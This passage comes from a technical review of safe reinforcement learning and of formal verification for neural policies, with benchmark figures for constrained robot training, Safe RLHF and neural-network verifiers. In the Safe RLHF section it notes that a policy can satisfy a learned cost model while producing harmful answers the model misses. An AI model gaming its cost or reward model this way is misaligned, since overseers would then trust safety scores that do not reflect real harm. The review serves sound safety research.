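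To fix this, they stagger the resets, a technique other researchers had introduced for ordinary reinforcement learning. With 2,000 copies, they form 100 groups of 20 and place each group ten steps further into the episode than the last. Every update then has 20 samples of every stretch of the episode, all from the current policy. Adding up the average costs of the 100 stretches gives an estimate of the whole episode's cost.

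Two errors remain. The estimate is noisy, and earlier policies chose the states in which the stretches begin. Lim and Yoo therefore tighten the limit and require

Ĵ_c + β + ε ≤ 25,

where Ĵ_c is the estimated cost, β allows for noise and ε for the inherited starting states. A neural network estimates ε. The noise allowance comes from a standard statistical inequality:

β = √(2S² ln(2/δ) / E) + 7R ln(2/δ) / (3(E − 1)).

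Here E is the number of copies, S² is the variance of their costs, R is the largest cost one copy could contribute, and δ is the accepted chance of error, which Lim and Yoo set at 5%. Each of a copy's ten steps counts 100 times, so R is 1,000. The second term alone lowers the limit of 25 by 4.3 with 2,000 copies and by 1.1 with 8,000.

They tested this with CPO on a Safety Gym-style goal task with a point-like robot. With ordinary resets and 2,000 copies, the average cost at the end of training was 55.5, more than twice the limit. Staggered resets gave these results over eight random seeds:

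| Parallel copies | Cost, limit as given | Reward | Cost, tightened limit | Reward | Reward lost by tightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 27.1 | 14.6 | 13.9 | 7.6 | 48% |
| 4,000 | 26.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 | 13.4 | 22% |
| 8,000 | 27.0 | 21.2 | 21.2 | 18.8 | 11% |
| 32,000 | 25.1 | 23.8 | 23.1 | 23.4 | 2% |

Staggering removes most of the overshoot, and tightening removes the rest, with a drawback that shrinks as the number of copies grows. Part of the rise in reward comes from more experience, since every run had 500 updates and 8,000 copies produce four times as many steps as 2,000. For the same number of steps, the robot generally learned less from short stretches than from whole episodes, so the gain is in hours saved.

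Nearly all the improvement in safety came from β. The correction for inherited states made little difference, and Lim and Yoo suggest testing it on tasks where those states matter more. A variant that replaced the counted costs with a neural network's predictions of cost still averaged 26.9 with 8,000 copies and a tightened limit, because β does not account for the network's prediction errors. The guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because a 5% chance of error at each update would permit about 25 unsafe policies in a run of 500 updates.

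*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that runs the simulator and the learner on the same graphics chip. It reached about a million steps per second on two tasks and 340,000 on a humanoid. That is 25 to 180 times the peak speed of Safety-Gymnasium, the most widely used benchmark of this kind. The paper's full set of experiments took two weeks on one chip and would have taken close to a year on the older software.

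They used the speed to compare seven safe learning methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten seeds and 500 million steps per run. The Lagrangian version of PPO kept its cost below the limit in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and level, but earned the highest reward of any safe method in only two. P3O, which raises a penalty when the policy breaks the limit, came first in eight and stayed below the limit in 17. FOCOPS, which restricts the size of each update much as CPO does, came first in six and stayed below the limit in 20.

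Faster simulation did not fix the overshoot. On a task where a humanoid must run below a speed limit, P3O's average excess over all of training was larger than the limit itself. Its final policy was safe, so a table of final scores would not show the violations during training.

The rankings also depend on tuning and random variation. On a block-pushing task, Tomilin and colleagues lowered a general PPO setting that controls how far each update can move the policy, and the reward of three methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, ahead of FOCOPS. With three random seeds, the 95% confidence interval extended on average 40% of the score in either direction, and with five it still extended 22%. Many older comparisons in this field may therefore have ranked methods by luck or by tuning.

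Learning from camera images was harder. With images of 64 by 64 pixels, no method learned a meaningful policy on five of the eight tasks. Unconstrained PPO also failed on those five, so the constraint was not the only cause. On the other three, images lowered the reward and made it harder to stay within the limit.

Running more steps per second makes some of the sample requirements from theory practical, but not all of them. By Vaswani and colleagues' formula, the coarse grid needed 400 billion samples, which would take most of a year at 20,000 steps per second but less than five days at a million. By Mestres and colleagues' formula, a single update of their humanoid required more than 200 billion runs. With 500 decisions per run, at the steps per second Tomilin and colleagues reached with their humanoid, that update would take about nine years.

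### Several limits at once

Most real systems have more than one limit. A delivery robot has to avoid hazards, save its battery and stay upright. Each added limit either shrinks the set of feasible policies or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the two-route robot uses 20 units of battery on the short route and 40 on the long one, and may use at most 32 on average. The hazard limit of 25 means it can take the short route on at most 50% of its runs, while the battery limit means it must do so on at least 40%. Each limit alone allows at least half of the possible mixtures of the two routes, but together they allow only those that use the short route on 40% to 50% of runs.

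Now suppose the engineer lowers both limits by 10% as a safety margin. The hazard limit becomes 22.5, so the robot can take the short route on at most 45% of runs. The battery limit becomes 28.8, so it must take the short route on at least 56% of runs. No policy meets both limits, although each margin is small and the original problem had a solution.

Margins also have to grow with the number of limits. If an algorithm checks three limits and its overall chance of error must be at most 5%, the simplest safe choice is to allow each check a third of that. In Lim and Yoo's formula, this makes the two terms of β larger by 14% and 30%. The data requirements may rise much more. The safest policy stays 25 units below the hazard limit when that is the only limit, but with both limits, no policy stays more than about 1.4 units below both at once. If the data needed still grows with the inverse square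 of this slack, as it does for one limit, the robot needs about 300 times as much.

A further difficulty for a Lagrangian method is that its multipliers, one per limit, affect each other. When the hazard multiplier rises, the robot switches to the long route and uses more battery. The battery multiplier then rises and pushes the robot back toward the shorter route. Each multiplier already responds late to its own cost, and must also respond to the delayed swings of the other.

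Experiments with several limits tend to be less demanding than this example. Lim and Yoo trained a simulated four-legged Laikago robot to follow speed commands, with limits on tilting by more than 15 degrees, letting its body drop below 0.35 metres, and putting its feet down at the wrong times. They used CRPO, an algorithm that improves the reward when the estimated costs are acceptable and otherwise takes a step to reduce cost. With 8,000 copies, the robot earned more reward than with conventional training, in much less time. But a robot that keeps its balance is likely to keep its height as well, so meeting one of those two limits mostly helps meet the other, and Lim and Yoo deliberately left the limit on foot timing loose. They warn that tightening several constraints may be overly conservative and restrict learning, and they recommend looking for alternatives.

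Reward also falls faster as safety limits get stricter. When Tomilin and colleagues varied the single limit in their tasks, lowering it from 25 to 15 reduced the Lagrangian method's reward by much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. Stacked margins push a policy towards the strict end of the range, where each further unit of safety sacrifices the most reward.

### Many agents

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. For a million robots with five actions each, that number has almost 699,000 digits. No central policy could choose among so many joint actions, so each robot needs its own policy or a copy of a shared one.

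Separate policies create a coordination problem. Suppose two robots approach each other in a corridor, both on the north side. Either robot could avoid a collision by moving to the south side if the other stayed north. But if both policies update this way at the same time, both robots move south and collide there.

Multi-Agent CPO, which Shangding Gu and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids this by updating the agents one after another in a random order. The first robot changes its policy, and the second robot's update then takes that change into account. Each agent takes the same kind of restricted step as in ordinary CPO. In theory, this raises the joint reward while keeping every agent within its cost limits.

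Updating agents one after another becomes slow in a large fleet. If one update takes a second, a round of updates for a million separate policies takes about eleven and a half days. The safety guarantee also weakens, because the bound on each agent's cost includes a term for how much every agent's policy changes. To keep the total change the same, each of a million agents can change its policy only a millionth as much as a single agent could.

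Multi-Agent CPO gives each agent a cost that depends on the state and that agent's own action. This works for a joint's torque limit, but a collision depends on the actions of both robots. In the corridor, the collision cost is 1 if both robots choose the same side, north or south, and 0 if they choose different sides. No sum of separate costs for each robot's choice can reproduce this. In such a sum, the two same-side cases would have the same total as the two different-side cases, because each total would include each robot's north cost and south cost once, but the actual totals are 2 and 0.

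Engineers can avoid this by including the collision in the state, for example by counting it against a robot's limit whenever another robot comes within half a metre. But then a stationary robot can exceed its limit because another robot drove into it, and nothing in its own policy can prevent that. Individual limits also add up across a fleet. If each of a million robots has a one-in-a-million chance of being in a collision during a run, the expected number of robots in collisions is one per run.

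Other methods have each robot coordinate only with its near neighbours, assuming that a robot's influence fades quickly with distance. With five neighbours, a robot has to consider 15,625 joint actions, however large the fleet is. This is the most promising way to handle large fleets, but the assumption can fail in situations where safety matters. In dense traffic, for example, one braking car can stop a queue a kilometre long.

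Researchers have tested far fewer than a million agents. The tests of Multi-Agent CPO mostly divided the joints of one simulated body among a few agents, such as a running cheetah with six joints controlled by two, three or six agents. GCBF+, a 2024 method that learns a safety certificate from what each agent can sense nearby, was tested with up to 1,024 simulated agents. It relies on a certificate instead of an expected-cost limit, so it is only indirect evidence about constrained learning. A million agents is about a thousand times as many as in the largest GCBF+ test, and more than a hundred thousand times as many as in the Multi-Agent CPO tests.

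Faster simulators have not yet closed this gap. Tomilin and colleagues did not test multi-agent learning, and the two accelerated multi-agent benchmarks in their survey, JaxMARL and VMAS, lack safety constraints.

### Language models and the learned cost

A Lagrange multiplier is one number whether the policy has a thousand weights or seven billion, so the training loop barely changes as the model grows. Measuring the quantity being constrained is harder. A simulator can count the steps a robot spends on a hazard, but it can't count the harm in a paragraph of text.

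*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied constrained learning to a language model. It built on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to score well with it. A single preference combines judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. If a user asks for help with a crime, for example, the more detailed answer may be both more helpful and more harmful. Dai and colleagues therefore had people rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label whether each answer was safe in all 14 categories of harm. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model gives harmful answers a positive score and safe ones a negative score.

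Dai and colleagues first required the cost to be at most zero for every answer to every prompt. Because this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, they limited the average cost instead. An average is an especially weak constraint here because the cost can be negative, so safe answers can offset harmful ones. For example, nine answers that score −1 and one that scores +8 average −0.1, which meets the limit despite the harmful answer. This cannot happen when the cost counts a robot's steps in a hazard, because that count is never negative. Dai and colleagues added an adjustable constant to the average to make the limit stricter, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

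Over three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, the share of answers that people marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the evaluation prompts. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. In the first round, the researchers tried seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable multiplier.

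The cost model was much less reliable than those figures suggest. It classified 95.62% of test answers correctly in the first round, but only 84.54% in the second, when the researchers began to add prompts that had broken the language model's safeguards, and 85.88% in the third. Labelers agreed with each other on safety only 66.53% of the time. A policy can meet the limit on the cost model's score without becoming safer if it finds harmful answers that the cost model misses.

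Later work has strengthened different parts of Safe RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a formal guarantee, which Safe RLHF lacks, on how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost while the language model is generating text, without changing its weights. It also describes RAD, a 2026 method that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, because safe answers can offset harmful ones in an average. Any such guarantee still applies only to the cost function the method is given, so if that function is a learned model, the guarantee doesn't cover harms that the function misses.

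One way to avoid those blind spots is to do without the learned models. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) updates the policy directly from people's comparisons. It treats a conversation as a process with no fixed end, whereas Dai and colleagues considered only single answers. Its two algorithms provably converge to the best policy, and the number of human comparisons they need grows polynomially with the required accuracy. The method depends on having enough consistent human judgements rather than an accurate cost model.

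Learning directly from people also exposes them to the policies that the algorithm tries out. To find a direction of improvement, these methods run slightly altered copies of the current policy and ask people to judge the results. Some of the copies may be harmful even if the current policy is not. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every policy run during training, including these copies, to satisfy all the harmlessness constraints, and proves that its algorithm does so with high probability. Robotics has the same safe exploration problem, and the method borrows interior-point techniques used there. These techniques approach a limit from the safe side, so they need a safe policy to start from.

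These guarantees cover more than the experiments have tested. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a constrained method on Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million weights. The reward and cost models came from the Safe RLHF project and had seven billion weights, about a hundred times as many. Developers of the largest language models need a cost model that can detect harm in the output of a system at least as capable as the cost model itself.

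### Robot models

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction, such as "fetch the mug", and produce movements. With these models, constrained learning is again used to prevent physical harm, but the policies are far larger than those in Safety Gym. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one with a Lagrangian method in simulated homes, using 150,000 indoor scenes and 800,000 object models. The constraints covered five kinds of danger: getting stuck in corners, hitting obstacles no longer in view, damaging fragile items near the target, knocking down precariously placed objects, and touching dangerous equipment such as a lit stove.

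The total cost over three kinds of task was 83.58% lower than with FLaRe, a method that trains for task success alone, and the success rate was slightly higher. Most of that total came from fetching objects, where the cost fell from 43.4 to 8.1 per episode. The robot therefore still committed about eight violations per fetching episode.

In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) count a run as successful only if the robot finishes the task without any violation. By this measure, SafeVLA succeeded in 34% of fetching runs, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reported 64% by their more lenient measure.

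Tayal and Nambi replace the running total of costs with a prediction of the worst moment ahead. If ℓ(s) is a safety margin that becomes negative when the robot breaks a rule, they estimate, leaving discounting aside,

V(s) = max over policies of min over future steps of ℓ(s_t).

If V is negative in a state, even the safest policy would eventually break a rule from there. During training, a neural network estimates this quantity for the action the robot is about to take. If the action looks safe, the update optimizes only the task reward. Otherwise, it moves the action towards safety, regardless of reward. A robot in open space is therefore not penalized for dangers elsewhere, whereas it would be with a Lagrange multiplier that applies everywhere. The method still uses a multiplier-like weight, but only in the unsafe cases.

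| Simulated task | Success without violations, SafeVLA | ShieldVLA | Cost per episode, SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a simple car | 22% | 32% | 2.66 | 1.30 |
| Driving a TurtleBot indoors | 34% | 54% | 14.6 | 6.90 |
| Finding a place in a home | 59% | 68% | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Fetching an object | 34% | 49% | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Reaching past an obstacle | 34% | 45% | 13.4 | 3.50 |

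Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57%, but the figures in the table give about 47% if each task counts equally. To test whether the switch between reward and safety was responsible, they replaced it with an ordinary Lagrangian penalty on the TurtleBot task, using the same safety network. Success fell from 54% to 33%, while the cost rose only from 6.9 to 7.8. The switch therefore mainly helped the robot finish its task.

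The safety margins in these experiments came from a separate eight-billion-parameter AI model, which scored each camera frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle was. The researchers calibrated these scores against one safe-or-unsafe label per episode. Tayal and Nambi claim no guarantee, because the safety network inherits errors from the scores and from limited data. The network also needs plenty of experience close to danger, which is hard to collect when accidents are rare, as the most serious ones often are.

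*SafeDojo* (2026) also replaces the simulator with a learned model. A video model predicts the camera image after each movement, one network estimates whether the task is succeeding, and another predicts the chance of contact with an obstacle. The policy trains only on these predictions, with a Lagrange multiplier on the predicted cost. The video model and the contact predictor learned from 1,500 simulated runs for each group of four tasks, and half of those runs contained collisions.

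On tasks with obstacles near the target, the policy completed 53.25% of runs without a collision, compared with 45.00% for SafeVLA. When the obstacles were along the robot's path, an arrangement neither method had trained on, the rates were nearly equal, at 49.62% for the policy and 49.50% for SafeVLA. In a small number of trials on a real robot arm, the policy completed 76% of runs and completed 70% without a collision.

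The predicted cost at the chosen point in training was 0.101, about half the limit of 0.2, but on the tasks with obstacles near the target the policy completed 64.50% of runs in all, so at least 11% of runs involved a collision. Part of the gap arises because the limit applies to the average predicted risk over the 16 most dangerous steps and never required the robot to avoid all contact. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that meeting this limit does not establish that the policy meets the original constraint in deployment. *VLSA* (2025) objects more broadly that with training-based methods such as SafeVLA, nothing explicitly enforces the limit once training ends, so the robot's safety depends on the network's output.

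## Can a single decision of a neural policy be proved safe?

Once training ends, a policy network is a fixed function, so a computer can analyse it without running a robot. Verification means proving that the function has a given property for every input in a given set. The easiest properties to check concern a single decision.

Suppose an obstacle stands directly in front of the robot. The policy reads sixteen laser distances and scores each of three actions: drive forward, turn left and turn right. The robot takes the action with the highest score. Each laser reading may be wrong by up to 5 centimetres. Could any combination of errors in that range make the robot drive forward?

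Formally, the problem consists of the network f, a set X of possible inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs. Here X contains all readings within 5 centimetres of the true distances, and Y contains all outputs in which "forward" has the highest score. The decision is safe if no x in X gives an output f(x) in Y. The survey by Marzari and colleagues calls this *step-wise* verification, because it covers a single decision and not its consequences.

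Testing can find an unsafe input but cannot prove that none exists. If each of 16 laser readings is tested at only ten levels, there are 10^16 combinations. Testing them at a million per second would take more than 300 years and would still leave the values between those levels untested.

### Searching for an unsafe input

Exact methods exploit the simple structure of most policy networks. Each neuron computes a weighted sum x of its inputs and then usually applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x). The neuron therefore has two modes. It passes x on unchanged if x is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. If the mode of every neuron is fixed, the whole network is a linear function, and solving a linear program quickly shows whether any input leads to an unsafe action. But a network with 300 neurons has 2^300 combinations of modes, or about 2 × 10^90, which is too many to check one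 by one.

Solvers try to avoid checking every combination of neuron modes. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that meet a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. It first solves the linear part of the problem while letting some neurons violate the ReLU rule, then repairs those neurons. It considers a neuron's two modes separately only if the repairs keep failing. Newer solvers such as NeuralSAT also record which combinations of modes led to a contradiction, so they can skip any later combination that contains one of them.

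Mixed-integer solvers reach the same answer by describing each neuron's mode with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If the neuron's input x always lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output y has to satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l·(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces y = x, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. General-purpose optimisation software can then search for an unsafe input.

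Both kinds of solver are sound, meaning they never report an unsafe policy as safe, and complete, meaning they always return an answer given enough time. If the decision is unsafe, they also return a counterexample, such as a set of laser readings that sends the robot into the obstacle. An engineer can confirm the counterexample by feeding those readings to the network.

### Bounding all the outputs at once

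Bound propagation works out a range that must contain every possible output. It starts with the range of each input and calculates the range of each neuron, layer by layer.

For a small example, let x be the laser error, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Suppose that "turn left" always scores 1.5, "turn right" always scores less, and "forward" scores

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The robot is safe as long as y stays below 1.5. Each of the two neurons has an output between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives a range of [0, 2] for their sum, y. This range includes values above 1.5, so it doesn't prove that the robot is safe. But the two neurons can never both be positive, so the true range of y is [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives a wider range because it treats the neurons as independent.

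Splitting the input range at 0 solves the problem. For x between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs between 0 and 1, so y lies in [0, 1]. The other half gives the same range for y. Since y stays below 1.5 in both halves, the decision is safe.

Better bounds can make a split unnecessary. Linear relaxation bounds each neuron's output between two straight lines instead of two constants. On the range [−1, 1], ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels the x terms and gives 1, the exact maximum of the sum. The result isn't always exact. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x), the best bound of this kind is 0.5, but the true maximum is 0. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN automatically adjust the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds, and split when that isn't enough.

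Even if the estimated range of outputs is too wide, the decision is proved safe when the range contains no unsafe output. If the range contains only unsafe outputs, every input in X is unsafe. If it contains both safe and unsafe outputs, the question is undecided, because the unsafe ones may come from loose bounds. Under the formal definition in the survey by Marzari and colleagues, a violation occurs only when the whole range is unsafe, so a policy that passes this test may still be unsafe for some inputs.

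In undecided cases, verifiers use *branch and bound*. They split the problem, bound each part, and split again any part that is still undecided. If "turn left" scored 0.8 in the example, the part from 0.9 to 1 would have outputs between 0.9 and 1, so every input in it would be unsafe. Many verifiers first run a quick search for a counterexample, which would find x = 1 immediately.

A verifier can split either the inputs or the modes of the neurons. Halving the range of each of five inputs creates 32 parts, but doing the same for each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image creates 2^3072. Verifiers therefore usually split neurons when the input is an image. *PREMAP* (2024) compared how quickly the two approaches map the inputs that lead to a given action. On CartPole, where a cart with four state variables balances a pole, splitting inputs took 4.2 seconds and splitting neurons took 12.6.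 On LunarLander, a landing task with eight state variables, splitting inputs took 35.1 seconds and splitting neurons took 14.2.

The survey by Marzari and colleagues compares verifiers on policies for these two tasks, for aircraft collision avoidance, and for Dubin's rejoin, in which an aircraft must return to its place in a formation. The policies are all fully connected ReLU networks that choose from a short list of actions, and the questions concern sensor noise. Many verifiers did about equally well on the collision-avoidance networks. On the other tasks, bound propagation was consistently faster than exact solvers as the number of questions grew.

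### Why no method is fast on every network

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof shows that a fast verifier could also solve 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem. The task in 3-SAT is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c".

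A network can represent such a formula. Each input is 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when the clause above is false and 0 when it is true, so a formula is satisfied when all its clause neurons output 0. An input could also lie between 0 and 1, so two more neurons per variable compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only at 0 and 1. If we call an input unsafe when it makes all these quantities zero, the network has an unsafe input exactly when the formula has a solution.

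Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark built on this principle in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the report on an annual contest between verifiers. The benchmark's networks encode 50 formulas that have a solution and 50 that do not. Because the answers are known in advance, it also exposes bugs in the verifiers.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and real policies are often much easier to verify. If bound propagation shows that a neuron's input stays between 0.2 and 0.7 for all of X, the neuron has only one possible mode and never needs a split. Another benchmark in the contest, Relusplitter, rewrites a network so that more of its neurons can change mode. The new network computes the same function but is harder to verify, so the difficulty depends on how a policy is built as well as on the function it computes.

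Counting the unsafe inputs is harder still. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that it is #P-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems in the counting class #P. In the construction above, every solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one unsafe input, so counting the unsafe inputs also counts the solutions, which is known to be #P-complete. Producing an exact description of the unsafe region is at least as hard, because the description could be used to count the unsafe inputs.

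### Mapping the unsafe inputs

Engineers may still want to know the whole unsafe region, because a single counterexample doesn't show whether a policy fails on one input in a billion or on most inputs. Knowing where it fails would help engineers choose between two imperfect policies, collect more training data in the right places, or block dangerous actions at run time.

The exact algorithm in Marzari and colleagues' 2023 paper uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a box of inputs contains any unsafe inputs and whether it contains any safe ones. If the box contains both, the algorithm cuts it in half and repeats the checks on each half. Otherwise, the whole box is classified as safe or unsafe. In a toy network with two inputs between 0 and 1, checked in steps of 0.01, the algorithm found 8,951 unsafe inputs out of 10,201, a violation rate of 87.7%. This rate is the probability of a violation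 only if all inputs are equally likely, but a robot may encounter some readings constantly and others never.

The exact approach quickly becomes too slow, so researchers have turned to approximations. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called RF-ProVe. It samples inputs, trains decision trees to separate unsafe inputs from safe ones, and collects the boxes in which every sample was unsafe. It then tests each box with new samples and discards the box if any are safe.

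The survey reproduces results for RF-ProVe, the earlier probabilistic method ε-ProVe, and PREMAP. PREMAP is sound, meaning that every input it lists is unsafe. VCAS is another aircraft collision-avoidance system. The table shows the share of the unsafe region each method found and how long it took.

| Task | PREMAP (sound) | ε-ProVe (probabilistic) | RF-ProVe (probabilistic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 90.8% in 12.8 s | 90.5% in 0.65 s | 90.5% in 0.3 s |
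| CartPole | 75.5% in 32.4 s | 76.5% in 2 s | 76.8% in 4.5 s |
| LunarLander | 75.1% in 85.4 s | 76.5% in 12.2 s | 75.6% in 59 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | 78.7% in 656 s | 85.0% in 260 s | 90.1% in 66 s |

On VCAS, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, or about an hour and three quarters, to find the whole region. ε-ProVe was almost 10,000 times faster, but most of that gain came from finding only about 90% of the region. PREMAP also found about 90%, with proof, and was about 500 times faster than the exact method. ε-ProVe gained a further factor of 20 by giving up proof. That factor may be only about nine, since *PREMAP* reports 5.6 seconds for the same coverage on VCAS.

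A probabilistic answer leaves out part of the unsafe region, as PREMAP's does. It also lists some safe inputs as unsafe, though these made up at most 0.5% of the listed region in the survey's results. Finally, there is a small chance that the guarantee itself is wrong.

The last two are connected by a simple formula. Suppose an engineer wants at least a fraction R of each box to be unsafe. If the true fraction is lower, the chance that n random samples all turn out unsafe is less than R^n. To keep this chance below δ, the method needs

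n ≥ ln δ / ln R

samples. With R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, that is 1,379 samples per box, whatever the size of the network. This is why sampling scales so well. The risk of error applies to each box, however, so with 100 boxes the chance that at least one falls short could be close to 10%.

PREMAP's coverage figures are also estimated by sampling, because nobody can compute the exact size of the unsafe region on larger problems. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023), which used all four of these tasks, treats coverage as a measure of quality rather than a formal guarantee.

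The missing 10% matters most if an engineer uses the list to block dangerous actions, because the robot has no protection on the inputs the method missed. It is safer to map the inputs that lead to a *safe* action and let the robot act only on those. Gaps in a sound map then make the robot too cautious, but never unsafe. With a probabilistic map, the robot can still act unsafely on the small share of inputs that were wrongly included.

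### What verifiers can now settle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the state of the art. Thirteen verifiers competed on cloud computers of equal cost, and α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

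The oldest benchmark in the field is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small neural networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs, 300 neurons and five possible advisories. Verifiers check four properties on every network and six more on one network each, which makes 186 queries. When researchers first tried them, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per query, and α,β-CROWN needed only about two seconds for many of them. The network violated the property in 47 of the queries.

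Results on larger networks were more mixed:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 100% |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 99% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
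| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62% |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

The number of parameters doesn't determine the difficulty. Verifiers settled every question about the largest network in the table, while the vision transformers, with about 2,000 times fewer parameters, had the lowest score. Transformers are hard to verify because their attention mechanism isn't piecewise linear, so fixing a mode for each neuron doesn't make them linear. The questions also differ, as some of those about VGGNet16 allow a change to only one pixel, and verifiers had 20 minutes for each VGGNet16 question, compared with 100 seconds for the transformers. The organisers of several image benchmarks had also removed the easiest questions.

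Larger networks are harder to verify when other things are equal. Ladner and colleagues report on two image classifiers of different widths, both trained to be easy to verify, with every pixel allowed to change by up to 2/255 of its range. The wider network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4% compared with 83.5%. However, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.3% of test images for the wider network and 6.6% for the narrower one, even with 1,000 seconds per image. It could prove the right answer for 60.3% of images with the wider network, compared with 66.0% with the narrower one.

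The set X also tends to be small. The object-recognition questions are about robots whose cameras move slightly, by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof for such a small movement is of little use for a robot that shakes as it drives.

The aircraft taxiing controller shows one way to cover more realistic changes. It steers from camera images, which would normally mean thousands of inputs. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the researchers placed an image generator in front of the controller and verified the two networks as one. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A proof covers only the images that the generator can produce within the chosen input ranges.

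Simple methods already settle many questions. SuperSimple, a baseline entry, searches for a counterexample, computes linear bounds and stops if the answer is still unclear. It settled 46% of the main track without branching or a graphics chip. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to write the second-placed verifier, vibecheck, in two months. It settled 92% of the questions, two percentage points fewer than the winner.

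### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier can give a wrong verdict even when its method is sound, because the program may have bugs. Eight of the thirteen entries in 2026 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT gave 94 such answers and α,β-CROWN gave one. Agate, a new verifier, gave 955, partly because of a last-minute bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples.

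Wrong claims of safety are harder to catch than wrong claims of danger, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but there is no equally simple way to check that none exists. The contest accepts a claim of safety unless another verifier finds a counterexample. SobolBox sometimes declares a property safe after only sampling and optimisation. Its developer describes this as unsound, but the contest still counted 204 of these verdicts as correct.

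This also makes one of the contest's most striking results hard to interpret. A verifier called ACT reported proving all 200 vision-transformer properties, compared with 123 for the overall winner. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the questions with known counterexamples, and Kaulen and colleagues warned in 2025 that unsound verifiers might go undetected as a result. ACT may have found a much better method, but its perfect score is weak evidence of that.

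Most proofs also assume that the network computes with exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so an output very close to the boundary can be safe on one machine and unsafe on another. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for counterexamples in 2026 but acknowledge that rounding remains a problem. In the longer term, they want to require every safety claim to come with a proof that a separate program can check.

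### How large are the policies that need proofs?

Some policies now running on robots are within the size range of the networks in these tests. The humanoid policy that Mestres and colleagues trained has more than 160,000 weights, about twelve times as many as an ACAS Xu network and fewer than the taxiing controller. A verifier could probably answer narrow questions about one of its decisions, depending on how many sensor readings vary and by how much.

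The largest policies are far outside that range. Dai and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter language model is about 50 times as large as VGGNet16 and more than 500,000 times as large as an ACAS Xu network. It is also a transformer, the type of network on which verifiers did worst in the table. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the same conflict in robotics, where growing complexity has made learned policies useful but also harder to be confident in.

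Verifying a language model would require a definition of the unsafe set Y as well as a faster verifier. For the robot facing an obstacle, a comparison of three scores defines Y. For text, an engineer could verify the language model together with a learned cost model, but the proof would not rule out unsafe text that the cost model rates as safe.

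## Can a policy be proved safe over a whole run in its environment?

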